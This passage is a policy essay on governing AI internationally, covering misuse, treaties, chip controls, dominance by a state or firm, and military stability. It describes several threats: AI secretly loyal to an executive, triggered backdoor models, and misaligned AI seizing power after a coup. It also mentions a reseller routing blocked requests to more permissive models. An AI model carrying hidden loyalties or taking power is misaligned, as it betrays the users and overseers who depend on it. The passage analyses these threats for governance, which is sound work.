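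Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people will undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. A country cannot rely on the efforts of others if its own lack of effort lowers the result for everyone, including itself. The laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the prediction.

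Smallpox fits this pattern too. By Barrett's figures, eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and it saves the world about $1.35 billion a year, partly because countries could stop vaccinating. The last country with smallpox therefore had a strong reason of its own to eliminate it. Some poor countries needed money and expertise, but coordination and aid were enough. Barrett suggests that a treaty may be the wrong tool for weakest-link goods, because they require every country to take part.

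Eradication ended the cost of vaccination, but a country that closes the last gap in the world's defences against misuse has to keep paying to keep it closed. A government that expects gaps to stay open abroad also gains less from closing its own. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing a bioterrorist attack and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Voluntary promises and some aid might be enough if preventing misuse worked like eradication, but because of these differences they may not be. A binding rule could give each government more confidence that the others will do their part.

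### How much ten gaps matter

Suppose that each of 190 unregulated jurisdictions has an independent chance p of being the source of a catastrophic release in a given year. The chance of at least one release among n such jurisdictions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each unregulated country has a 1 per cent chance of producing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 85 per cent with all 190 countries unregulated and about 10 per cent with only ten. Nobody knows the true figure for each country, but 1 per cent is certainly too high for the present, since it would mean about two catastrophes a year. At 0.01 per cent, the chances fall to about 1.9 per cent with 190 unregulated countries and 0.1 per cent with ten.

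In this calculation, regulating 180 of the 190 countries removes most of the danger, whereas with a strict weakest-link good it would achieve nothing. A treaty can therefore be well worth having even if some states refuse to join. However, the calculation assumes that the rules work perfectly where they apply. If they only cut the risk in each regulated country from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance of a release with ten holdouts is about 24 per cent, and those ten account for more than a third of the expected releases.

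Independence is also doubtful, because plotters can move. If half of the plotters in the 180 regulated countries moved to the ten holdouts, the chance would rise from 10 per cent to about 63 per cent, even with perfect rules elsewhere. If all of them moved, it would be 85 per cent again. Most plotters probably could not or would not emigrate, but they may not need to if they can use a foreign AI service or order DNA from abroad.

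A shared cause, such as the theft and publication of a dangerous model, would raise the risk in every country at once. In the extreme case, either all 190 countries have a release in a given year or none does. The chance of any release that year is then only 1 per cent, but a year with releases would be far more harmful. Guarding that one model would then do more good than any number of national laws.

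Some countries also add more risk than others by staying out of a treaty. A few countries have most of the AI developers, virologists and gene suppliers. One large holdout with all three could add more danger than the other holdouts combined, while ten small states with none of them might add very little. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how much protection a treaty gives.

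### Why a country might choose to be lax

Some governments lack the money or staff to regulate, but others may keep their rules lax to attract business. Suppose hosting lightly regulated AI services earns a small country $100 million a year but adds one in ten thousand to the yearly chance of a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The world's expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the host would bear a thousandth of the damage, its expected loss is $1 million a year, which leaves it a net gain of $99 million.

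Barrett describes a similar effect with pollution. Countries that cut their emissions raise costs for their own industry, so production shifts to countries that don't, and emissions there rise. It is still unclear whether AI companies would relocate on any scale to escape safety rules. But users already switch models to get around restrictions, as the reseller did when it sent the virologists' blocked requests to more permissive ones.

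How much a country gains from being lax depends on the rule. Hardly any paying customers want help making a virus, so a country that allowed such requests would gain little business and a terrible reputation. Rules that require companies to vet users, delay releases for testing or limit the size of training runs also affect ordinary customers, so a country without them could attract a lot of business. It is therefore easier to get countries to adopt narrow rules than broad ones, which need some way to stop states from undercutting one another, such as the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with countries that had not joined.

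### A law for every state at once

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including those that would never have joined a treaty. Members agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII allows the Council to decide on measures against a threat to the peace. In Resolution 1540, the Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to be such a threat. It required every state to adopt criminal laws, secure dangerous materials, and control its borders and exports.

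Until a few years earlier, the Council had mainly used these powers in particular crises. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, recounts that the permanent members negotiated the draft in a small group. When other governments could comment, most agreed that the substance was important but had reservations about the Council legislating for all states. Ahlström finds nothing in the Charter that clearly forbids such legislation, and regards how fully states carry out a resolution of this kind as the main sign of whether they accept it.

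By that measure the record is mixed. The Council called for first reports within six months. In October 2025, 21 years after the deadline, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee (2025). But a government can file a report without having passed a good law or enforcing one. The committee's tables of national measures, the *1540 Matrices*, carry a warning that they are not a tool for measuring compliance.

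Nobody else measures it with any authority. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the resolution requires no sanctions, and that the committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted. In March 2026 only six of the nine expert posts were filled and the committee had no chair, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wants the committee to oversee the experts less, while Russia wants them under strict direction.

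Applying the resolution's export controls to AI would also be difficult. They cover materials, equipment and technology that appear in relevant treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists, so an AI model might be covered in one country and not in another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article on the resolution, adds that officials would have to verify what a buyer does with an AI product and pay more attention to who the buyer is, as well as where the product is going. The Council could settle these questions with a new resolution, and its next full review of this one is due by December 2027. But any permanent member can veto a resolution, and the United States currently rejects global governance of AI.

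### Pressure through the banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. The standards are not legally binding, but ignoring them can be expensive. Reviewers assess each country, and the FATF puts those with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out agreed reforms, with a stricter list for the worst cases. Banks elsewhere then check business with listed countries more closely. When the lists changed on 30 October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American banks to take them into account, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.

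Monaco shows how this can work. The FATF put it on the grey list in June 2024 and by mid-October 2026 had found its plan substantially complete, according to *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (NEWS.MC, 2026). Two weeks later the FATF removed it, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Other countries move more slowly. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that Vietnam stayed on the list with a warning about its slow reforms. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are still on the stricter list, where Myanmar has been since October 2022, according to *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026).

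Grey-listing puts considerable financial pressure on a country. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. A country's removal from the list shows that its government has made the reforms the FATF asked for, but it is weaker evidence that money laundering there has fallen.

The FATF's list of countries with weak controls on money laundering is a good reason to think that gaps can be closed without a treaty. Havens depend on foreign customers, so they are vulnerable when those customers become wary. With a similar list for AI, cloud companies, chip makers and banks could see which countries had no serious controls on misuse, much as aviation audits identify countries with weak safety oversight. But the FATF's pressure works because binding laws in large financial centres make banks there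 careful, and it has worked poorly on governments, such as North Korea's, that are willing to live with isolation.

### Whether the chip suppliers could do it alone

Recruiting nearly every state may be unnecessary if a few control something every dangerous AI project needs. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, with machines from the Dutch company ASML. A handful of governments could refuse chips to any country that failed to control misuse.

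Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this supply chain narrow enough to monitor. They add that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. They also suggest that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if it kept its lead through export controls and protected its models from theft.

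This argument is persuasive for the most capable models, because a country's lax rules don't matter if it can neither train such a model nor obtain a copy. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so refusing chips to a lax country hardly hinders a small group that has downloaded one. The suppliers' control over chips therefore delays the spread of a capability by months instead of preventing it. A rule on publishing dangerous models would have to bind every country able to train them, including China, which develops many of the best open-weight models.

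Training also gets cheaper. If a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, it will cost about $1.2 million after four years, which many criminal groups could afford. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances improve the largest models too, so those with the most computing power stay ahead and can use their better AI for defence. They conclude that rules need only cover the most capable models at any given time. Their argument is plausible for software, where a better model can find and repair flaws before a weaker one exploits them. It is less convincing for biology. A model good enough to help start an epidemic doesn't become safer when a better one appears, and a lead in AI protects people only if somebody has used it to develop vaccines, air filters and earlier warnings.

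Smuggling is a smaller problem for controls on training than for controls on use. Aarne and Petrie write that when the United States tightened its definition of restricted chips in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal ways round the rules. Still, a large training run needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide in one place. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might spread a secret run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which would force inspectors to watch even fairly small data centres. But a few smuggled chips or gaming cards may be enough to run or alter a finished model. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that stop working if they are too far from an approved location or if a trusted authority declines to renew their licence. This could make smuggling much less useful, but it wouldn't affect the ordinary chips that people already own.

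### When a club is enough

A small group of states can prevent misuse as long as misuse requires something scarce that they control, such as large clusters of advanced chips or the closely guarded weights of a frontier model. They would still need binding commitments to one another, since each could win customers by selling to a country that the others had cut off. A state could prevent misuse without an agreement only if it controlled the whole supply, and other countries would then have to trust it.

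A law against misuse has to cover nearly every country once people can easily copy a dangerous capability, or when many countries can supply the missing ingredient, such as synthetic DNA. The law should require each state only to outlaw help with weapons of mass destruction, cooperate with foreign police, and make gene suppliers screen their orders. A country with no AI developers or gene suppliers would give up almost nothing by accepting it. Something like the Financial Action Task Force's lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering could put pressure on states that refused.

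States should start on the wider law before the club loses its advantage. The head start over open-weight models is months long, and some governments have taken more than two decades to send the Security Council a first report.

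## One state or one firm in sole control of obedient AI

Countries that relied on one superpower instead of a treaty to prevent the misuse of AI would have to trust that superpower. Successful alignment would give them less reason to trust it, because the superpower's leaders could use obedient AI to replace people who might refuse their orders.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders carried out the orders. Still, anyone who gives such an order has to consider how many people will refuse it.

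In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI able to do the jobs of soldiers, civil servants and other workers would let one person rule without them. Strikes would no longer give workers leverage, and a ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped the coup succeed. They are describing AI far beyond anything available when they wrote. It would surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and could run robots that replace soldiers.

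Forethought expects a danger of AI-assisted coups whether or not alignment succeeds. If alignment failed, the plotters would also be at risk, because misaligned AI might help with the coup and then take power itself. Reliable alignment would remove that risk for them. Value-aligned AI might refuse to take part, but somebody has to decide what its values are. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has decided which takes priority if the two conflict.

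### AI that speeds up AI research

Between states, the comparable danger is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals. The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 fell short of this, since it did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin. AI might produce a bigger lead because good AI helps its owner build better AI.

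If a leader progresses s times as fast as its rival, its lead grows by s − 1 months every month, measured in months of the rival's progress. A leader that starts seven months ahead and progresses twice as fast will be 19 months ahead after a year, or about 12 months ahead if it progresses only 1.4 times as fast. The rival can stop the gap from growing if it copies the leader's methods or gets as much help from its own AI.

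The best evidence on such a speed-up comes from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and interviewed about fifteen people. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index of model capability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8), and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

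METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and its stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. So Anthropic apparently believes that rivals could copy some of what makes it faster. This suggests that a company can lose this kind of lead if information leaks, and that companies are already trying to prevent such leaks.

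### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. He pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

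*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives a very different picture, reporting a performance gap of only about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 scored 8 points, or about 5 per cent, below the best closed ones on its index, where leading models reached about 160. That difference corresponded to a lag of four months.

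There are also two ways to measure a gap in months, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied both to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. The backward gap was about five months, since Kimi K3 matched American models from about that much earlier. The forward gap was more than eight months, since Moonshot would need until about late December to reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, counting from when Anthropic announced that model. For anyone worried about dominance, the forward gap matters more because it measures how long the leader has a capability to itself, but it is less certain because it requires a forecast.

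Both measures may understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the announcement. The United States also has more advanced chips, so it can run more copies of a model at once.

An eight-month lead in AI is not a decisive strategic advantage, because a country that far behind can still defend itself and retaliate. But the same lead would matter much more if AI research sped up several times over, and the evidence from Anthropic makes that reasonable to plan for.

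### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by becoming much richer than everyone else combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, explores this possibility and presents its conclusions as tentative. Economies have mostly grown exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do every kind of work, a country could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. Its growth rate would rise as its economy got bigger. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy that starts at Y₀ reaches this size after t years:

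Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The constant k sets how strongly an economy's size speeds up its growth. Suppose one economy starts with an output of 60 and initially grows by 5 per cent a year, while another starts at 40 and grows by 3.3 per cent. After ten years their outputs reach 120 and 60. After 18 years they reach 600 and 100, and the larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after 20 years, so it can describe growth only for a limited period. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

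Trade among other countries is one obstacle to this kind of dominance. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if its share stayed at that level, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. The United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half.

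Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers copy the leader. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American companies would earn the most from their AI by selling its advice abroad, for example to German firms that would use it to build robots in German factories. To stop this, the US government would have to ban profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

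A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems replaced the employees who know the secrets. This is plausible for research inside a data centre, but customers could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending its controls on chip exports. RAND reports that some people expect rivals to imitate an early leader and catch up, while others think the leader could entrench itself permanently. A leader might do so by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This possibility is remote, but it means that even a fairly short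 lead could have permanent effects.

Even a very rich country does not dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities. Aarne and Petrie warn that rapid progress in AI could remove the rival's nuclear deterrent too, through better missile defences or new ways to destroy its weapons in a first strike. The leader might never have to use these capabilities, because a government whose missiles no longer worked as a threat would have to accept much of what the leader demanded. This seems the least certain of the routes, because submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find all at once and no government could safely test its missile defences against a full nuclear attack.

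### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while it still has one. Some German generals reasoned this way in 1914, because Russia planned to finish a large expansion of its army by 1917. The rising state faces a commitment problem, because it can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

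Suppose two states share something worth 1 in each of six periods. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it. If they fight, the winner takes everything from that point on, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2 in total. The side that is falling behind has a 50 per cent chance of winning in the first period, but only 10 per cent after that.

If the weaker side fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 = 2.8. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 in the first period, when the leader might hand over everything to avoid a war. After that, the leader only has to offer what the weaker side could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3, so the weaker side attacks.

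Now suppose both sides accept a limit on AI, with inspections, that keeps the weaker side's later chance of winning at 40 per cent. Fighting later would then be worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 = 1.8 to the weaker side, so the leader has to offer it that much. Peace is then worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 to the weaker side, the same as war. If its later chance of winning is above 40 per cent, peace is better.

| | Side falling behind | Leader |
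|---|---|---|
| War now | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Peace without a limit | at most 1.3 | at least 4.7 |
| Peace with the limit | up to 2.8 | at least 3.2 |

The leader does better with the limit than with a war, but it does best if its rival lets it pull ahead. On these figures, it should accept the limit only if it thinks refusing would have at least about an 80 per cent chance of leading to an attack. A leader that expects its rival to back down will therefore resist a treaty that would benefit both sides if the rival meant to fight.

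In this example the weaker side would still gain from attacking if it lost less than 2 in the war, a third of everything at stake. It would lose far more in a nuclear war, so a nuclear power in decline would probably look for an option that would harm it less, such as sabotage.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that could reassure a state in this position. They point out that the danger could remain even under an agreement that fully solved loss of control. For one of these promises, they explicitly assume that the leading state has already shown others that its AI will not escape. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can therefore still accept these reasons for a rule.

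A balance-of-power guarantee prevents any major state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power used to train a model or the total capacity of their data centres, share their leading models, or develop frontier AI only in a joint project. They could also give each bloc a veto over the others' most ambitious training runs. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but those falling behind could use the threat of it to press the leader to slow down or share. Under a cap, a state with more computers can still gain an advantage by using them to find better algorithms, which get more out of the same permitted amount of training.

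A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader keep advancing but forbids it to threaten others. The leader could promise not to develop anything that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, as the superpowers partly did in the ABM Treaty, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Leaders would much prefer this promise because they give up less. But ten years after a state accepts it, the leader may have invented something the treaty doesn't mention, and the state may be too weak to renegotiate. Checking the promise could also require monitoring a country's entire research system.

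In the six-period example, a balance-of-power guarantee keeps the weaker side's chance of winning from falling. A sovereignty guarantee only partly solves the commitment problem, because the weaker side becomes less likely to win and must trust the leader not to take advantage. States that are behind should therefore press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have something to bargain with.

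Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model in which states value winning the race at 1.5 times the existing balance, and the first to break the agreement has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. They find that a perceived 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in a renewed race could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If losing is worth nothing, a 75 per cent chance of 1.5 is worth 1.125, and a chance of catastrophe of about 11 per cent reduces that to 1, the value of the existing balance.

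However, the catastrophes they consider include loss of control as well as misuse and war. If AI is easy to align, catastrophe is less likely, so breaking the agreement looks more attractive. The agreement then needs faster detection of cheating, so that the first to cheat gains less. In the same model, if detection limited the cheater's chance of winning to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.9 even with no risk of catastrophe.

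### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to prevent dominance. They argue that a great power would not let a rival use AI to seek dominance. It would spy on the rival's project, attack it with malware and, if nothing else worked, bomb the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A sceptic about treaties can conclude that no treaty is needed, because no great power will try for dominance if they all expect sabotage.

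Rival governments may well already think this way, and the threat does not depend on trust. But a government has to know when to carry it out. METR had Anthropic's cooperation for eleven weeks and estimated the speed-up at about 2 times, but according to Bot Mutiny, it would not be surprised if the real figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. A foreign spy agency watching from outside would know far less. Its government might strike a data centre that was doing nothing unusual, or wait until its rival could fight off the attack. Sabotage also protects only states capable of it. Brazil and Indonesia could not credibly threaten an American or Chinese data centre.

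A treaty could make the threat of sabotage safer by defining which projects count as a bid for dominance and by letting inspectors check before any state attacks. Nuclear deterrence also combined threats with a treaty, since the superpowers relied on their missiles and signed the ABM Treaty. Aarne and Petrie present their mutual veto as a less destructive version of sabotage, because a state could stop a rival's computers without blowing them up.

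### Whether a leading democracy should keep its lead

Many Americans would answer that the safest outcome is for the United States to stay ahead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, after which industrial countries pulled ahead of the rest, and describes current policy as laying the groundwork for American AI dominance. If either a democracy or a dictatorship had to dominate the world, most people would have good reason to choose the democracy, and an agreement that slowed only democracies would be bad.

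But a democracy can stay ahead in medicine, science and industry without seeking dominance, and can promise not to disarm everyone else. If it does become dominant, everyone's freedom depends on one country's constitution, and obedient AI weakens the people inside that country who defend it. Forethought warns that a successful coup in the leading country could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world. Davidson's work on economic growth adds that a small group that had seized power would find it easier than an elected government to block the spread of technology. So the larger the lead, the more there is to gain from a coup. A rival government also has the same reason to attack early whether or not the state pulling ahead is a democracy.

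The United States leads in AI, and its present government will not sign a treaty that limits it. Nothing suggests that this government thinks an attack is 80 per cent likely. But leading states have accepted limits before. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt the British navy, and it settled for equality because a race would have been expensive. A state is also more likely to accept limits when it doubts that it will still be ahead in ten years, and estimates of how fast AI research is speeding up range widely enough to justify some doubt.

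### When the power belongs to a firm

A company could reach a similar position from inside a state. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take power:

- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, to design weapons, or to hack an army's robots.
- Singular loyalty: an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that openly follow one leader.
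- Secret loyalties: a developer builds AI that appears to serve its users while working for somebody else.

Success at alignment can help a plotter build AI with secret loyalties. A chief executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. The army's system would then be perfectly aligned with the executive instead of the army. He would need only part of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other troops stayed out of it. Researchers have built test models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, although nobody has shown that a company has done this for political ends.

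A seller can easily export an AI system with secret loyalties, because a foreign ministry or power company that buys it usually cannot inspect how the seller trained it.

No firm has a monopoly today. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier firms and dozens of strong Chinese developers. But the leaders may not stay close together. When scaling01 fitted trends to Epoch's index and included an estimate for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by about 14. A short run of releases is weak evidence of a lasting trend, but we would expect to see this pattern if one firm were starting to pull away.

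Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which Davidson calls unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to build more factories and machines than everyone else combined before rivals caught up. Starting from $1 trillion of physical capital, it would need to double that every month for nine months to pass the world's $400 trillion. Davidson estimated that machines would double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrives, though he later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought.

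At present, a firm is subject to its home state, which has courts, police and an army, and a government that saw a company building a rival economy would have strong reason to step in. But the government would have to see what was happening, and Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the companies themselves. A government may also hesitate to act against a firm whose AI runs the country's tax system and air defences. If the state does take control, people abroad face a state with exclusive access to AI instead of a firm, which may be no better for them.

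### Why national competition law may not be enough

Most rich countries have laws against monopolies, but gaps in those laws weaken the case for treating one firm's control of AI as a domestic problem. In both the United States and the European Union, a firm may lawfully become dominant by making a better product, and the authorities must show that it abused its position or excluded competitors unfairly. An AI company that pulled ahead by using its models to do its research would not have broken these rules.

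Antitrust cases are also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. In August 2024 the court ruled that Google had broken the law, and in September 2025 it decided on remedies. By then AI chatbots had changed the market. A firm whose models were doubling the pace of its research could develop several generations of models in the same five years.

Competition law mainly protects buyers in the country that enforces it. American courts have little interest in how an American monopoly treats customers in Kenya, and the American government might prefer to keep one strong national champion. The European Union can fine a foreign firm up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which deters companies that need the European market. A small country lacks that leverage, and if its hospitals and ministries rely on the firm, banning it would hurt the country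 more than the firm.

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that countries without frontier AI may permanently lose the ability to compete economically and politically. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* raises a concern about sovereignty, since a dominant power might want a dependent country's land, a military base or a resource. The United States applied this kind of pressure on a small scale in March 2025, when it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pushing Kyiv towards ceasefire talks. Ukraine had other sources of intelligence, but a country that ran its government on one foreign AI service might have no alternative.

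### What an international rule would require

The answers to the first three of the four questions support a binding international rule against sole control. The danger persists even if AI is obedient, it crosses borders, and a voluntary promise from a firm or state is least reliable once that firm or state is too strong for anyone to enforce the promise. The answer to the fourth question, whether a checkable rule would do more good than harm, depends on the rule's contents. Besides the guarantees between great powers, the rule would need to impose at least three duties.

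Forethought recommends that developers give several independent bodies access to their most capable models, so that no small group has sole access. An international version would extend this to foreign governments and to evaluators outside the home state. Other countries could check compliance fairly easily for models sold commercially, because they would notice if the model they received was much weaker than the one the company sold at home. They would find it harder to notice a model that the company used only internally, so the rule would also have to require developers to declare internal models and let inspectors see how they use their computers.

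Another duty is to accept audits for secret loyalties. Forethought wants auditors to examine the models, training data and training code, and wants several groups to test the models independently. Auditors from rival countries would be harder to bribe or intimidate as a group, but companies would fear for their trade secrets, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings. An audit might also miss a well-hidden loyalty, so armies and ministries should buy critical systems from more than one supplier to keep a single compromised model from controlling everything. Forethought adds that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A treaty could require each state to write that limit into its own law, though other states would struggle to check whether a secretive government obeyed.

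The third duty is not to cut off states that depend on the service. A supplier could still raise prices or end a contract after long notice, but neither it nor its government could use a sudden shutdown to extract concessions. Any breach would be obvious immediately. Small states would probably gain more from this duty than from the others. A leader would give up little by accepting it, unless the leader planned to threaten shutdowns.

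Shared access partly conflicts with the rules against misuse, because each government that receives a model is another place from which a spy could steal it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that specially built chips could let another state run a model privately, without that state being able to copy it or remove its safeguards and without the owner being able to take it back. That would protect a dependent state very well, but nobody could quickly stop a government that used the model to attack its neighbours. A treaty would have to list the few grounds on which a supplier may suspend access, such as help with a biological weapon, and give the decision to a body that the supplier's government does not control.

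## Military competition between states with controllable AI

Two states can make each other less safe with AI even if neither could dominate the other. Specialists judge such a rivalry by two standards. It has arms-race stability if neither side has a strong reason to answer the other's weapons with more of its own, and crisis stability if neither side would gain by attacking first in a confrontation. Two countries with plenty of well-hidden missiles may be fairly safe in a crisis and still waste large sums on an arms race.

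Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build a large force of AI-guided missiles and drones that can attack within minutes. The table gives A's result first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A is one point better off if it builds, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither built. This happens even though every weapon obeys its owner and neither government makes a mistake. The outcome could change if building alone were worth only 2.5 points instead of 4, because each state would then prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do so.

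A similar calculation applies in a crisis. Suppose neither side loses anything if both wait. If only one strikes, it loses 30 and its victim loses 100, and if both strike at once, each loses 80. A government that thinks its rival will strike with probability q expects to lose 100q by waiting and 30(1 − q) + 80q by striking, so striking has the lower expected loss once q is above 60 per cent. If AI makes surprise attacks more effective, so that a side striking alone loses only 10, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent. Each government knows that its rival is doing the same calculation, which gives both a reason to raise their estimate of q.

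### How obedient AI could make war more likely

A state whose rival can attack within minutes will want to decide just as quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the screen showed only five missiles and a real attack would probably have involved many more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Better alignment would not have prevented the error, because the system had no aims of its own. It was caught because a person had a few minutes to question the report. A government that automates its response to save those minutes loses the chance to catch such errors.

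Waiting is also harder for a state that fears its missiles are vulnerable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that a state has a motive to escalate first if it fears AI could track its submarines. It would have the same motive if it feared AI could disable the system that sends them orders. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will ever make a disarming first strike reliable, partly because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its computers from outside networks. He is probably right. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe about a technology, and a false belief that the submarines are exposed could lead to war as easily as a true one.

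Conventional fighting could spread to nuclear command systems by accident. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that a state attacking its rival's military computer networks might blind the rival and set off something like Dead Hand, the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation. This could happen even if the attacker's AI hit exactly the network it was told to hit.

Rivals will also misjudge each other because progress in AI is hard to observe. Kreps builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others feel less safe. When those other states cannot tell defence from preparation for attack, they assume the worst. Spy satellites could count missiles, but AI progress is hidden in data, private code and computer clusters. Even missiles were hard to count at first, and in the late 1950s many American officials believed that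 the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had only a handful, but by the time satellites confirmed this, the United States was already expanding its own force.

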